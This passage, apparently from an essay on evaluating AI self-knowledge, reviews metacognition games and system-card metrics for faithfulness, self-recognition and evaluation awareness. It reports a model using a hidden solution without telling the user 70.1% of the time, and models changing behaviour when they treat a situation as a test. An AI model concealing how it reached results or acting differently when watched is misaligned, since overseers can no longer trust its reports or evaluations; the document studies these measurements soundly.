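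Bai concludes that no method was consistent with itself or with the others. This is a good reason not to use one method to check another, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The methods may describe different parts of the same computation. The study also uses "explanation" to mean recognising a situation, which has little to do with whether a model's stated reasons are faithful.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) describes two games that separate two capacities more cleanly. In one, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate whose record it has seen. To do well, it has to recognize when it is likely to be right. In the other, the model is told that its previous answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one, so it needs to predict what it would have said.

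In the teammate game, Ackerman controlled for signs of difficulty that any reader could see in the question. The remaining correlations with the models' decisions were at most about 0.3–0.5. In the other game, some models might change their answers just because the prompt is different, so he compared their answers with those they gave when told only that their response had been lost. He also checked whether they were choosing at random or picking implausible options.

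Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini avoided their earlier answers on both sets of questions in a way that these other strategies couldn't explain. The pattern across models differed from the one in the teammate game, and Ackerman concludes that the games test separate skills. A tester who used only one game could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other skill.

### What developers report

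Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, already scores several of the capacities separately. Its automated audit has one score for how similarly the model behaves when a scenario is repeated, and another for how well the model's self-descriptions match its behaviour. A third score, for "unfaithful thinking", records whether the model's reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only its final output.

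The last of these names is misleading under the definition of faithfulness used here. The score compares the reasoning with the output, and the two could agree even if neither shows what caused the answer. Another test in the same card comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks with the solution hidden among the files and checked whether it told the user when it had used that solution. Mythos 5.1 used a hidden solution without saying so 70.1% of the time.

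More controls would improve the score for matching self-descriptions. Its definition doesn't specify whether the self-description and the behaviour come from the same conversation. A peer control would also help, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 makes the same main points about its situation as Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. If models also describe their behaviour in similar ways, one model's description might fit several of them equally well.

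Anthropic also had another model interview Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, about 25 times for each of 41 questions. A judge model rated the consistency of Mythos 5.1's views at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the views are consistent, not that they are correct. In 89.8% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 warned that its self-reports are unreliable because it has little ability to introspect. The frequency of this warning doesn't show that it is correct either, and Anthropic suspects that a similar warning, about having been trained to answer positively, may come from the training data.

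The label "self-recognition" could also cause confusion, because it is used for two different things. Anthropic reports a "self-recognition bias" of 0.1 points out of 10, meaning the model grades bad work slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model wrote it. AwarenessBench uses "self-recognition" for the ability to pick out one's own writing without being told. A model could have either the bias or the ability without the other.

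Anthropic's newer card, for Mythos 5.2, also has a score with two targets. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts counted as showing evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript counted only if it showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced one of its choices. The increase could therefore mean that the model recognises tests more often, or that recognising them affects its behaviour more often. cheema also points out that the card gives little information about how much the behaviour changes, or in which direction.

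The newer card uses "calibrated" in yet another sense, to describe the model's judgment of ideas rather than its stated confidence in its answers. According to a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is poorly calibrated about novelty because it overestimates how original small variations on existing research are.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has separate chapters on hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions. The alignment chapter includes tests of whether the model deceives users about programming work, and the newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also lists a deception test separately. Such tests check a model's reports about work it has already done, but they don't show whether the model can predict what it will do next.

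OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the internal use of its coding tool. Such a simulation is a natural alternative to asking the model to predict its own behaviour. If a developer did both, the most useful figure to publish would be how much the model's answers improved the forecast.
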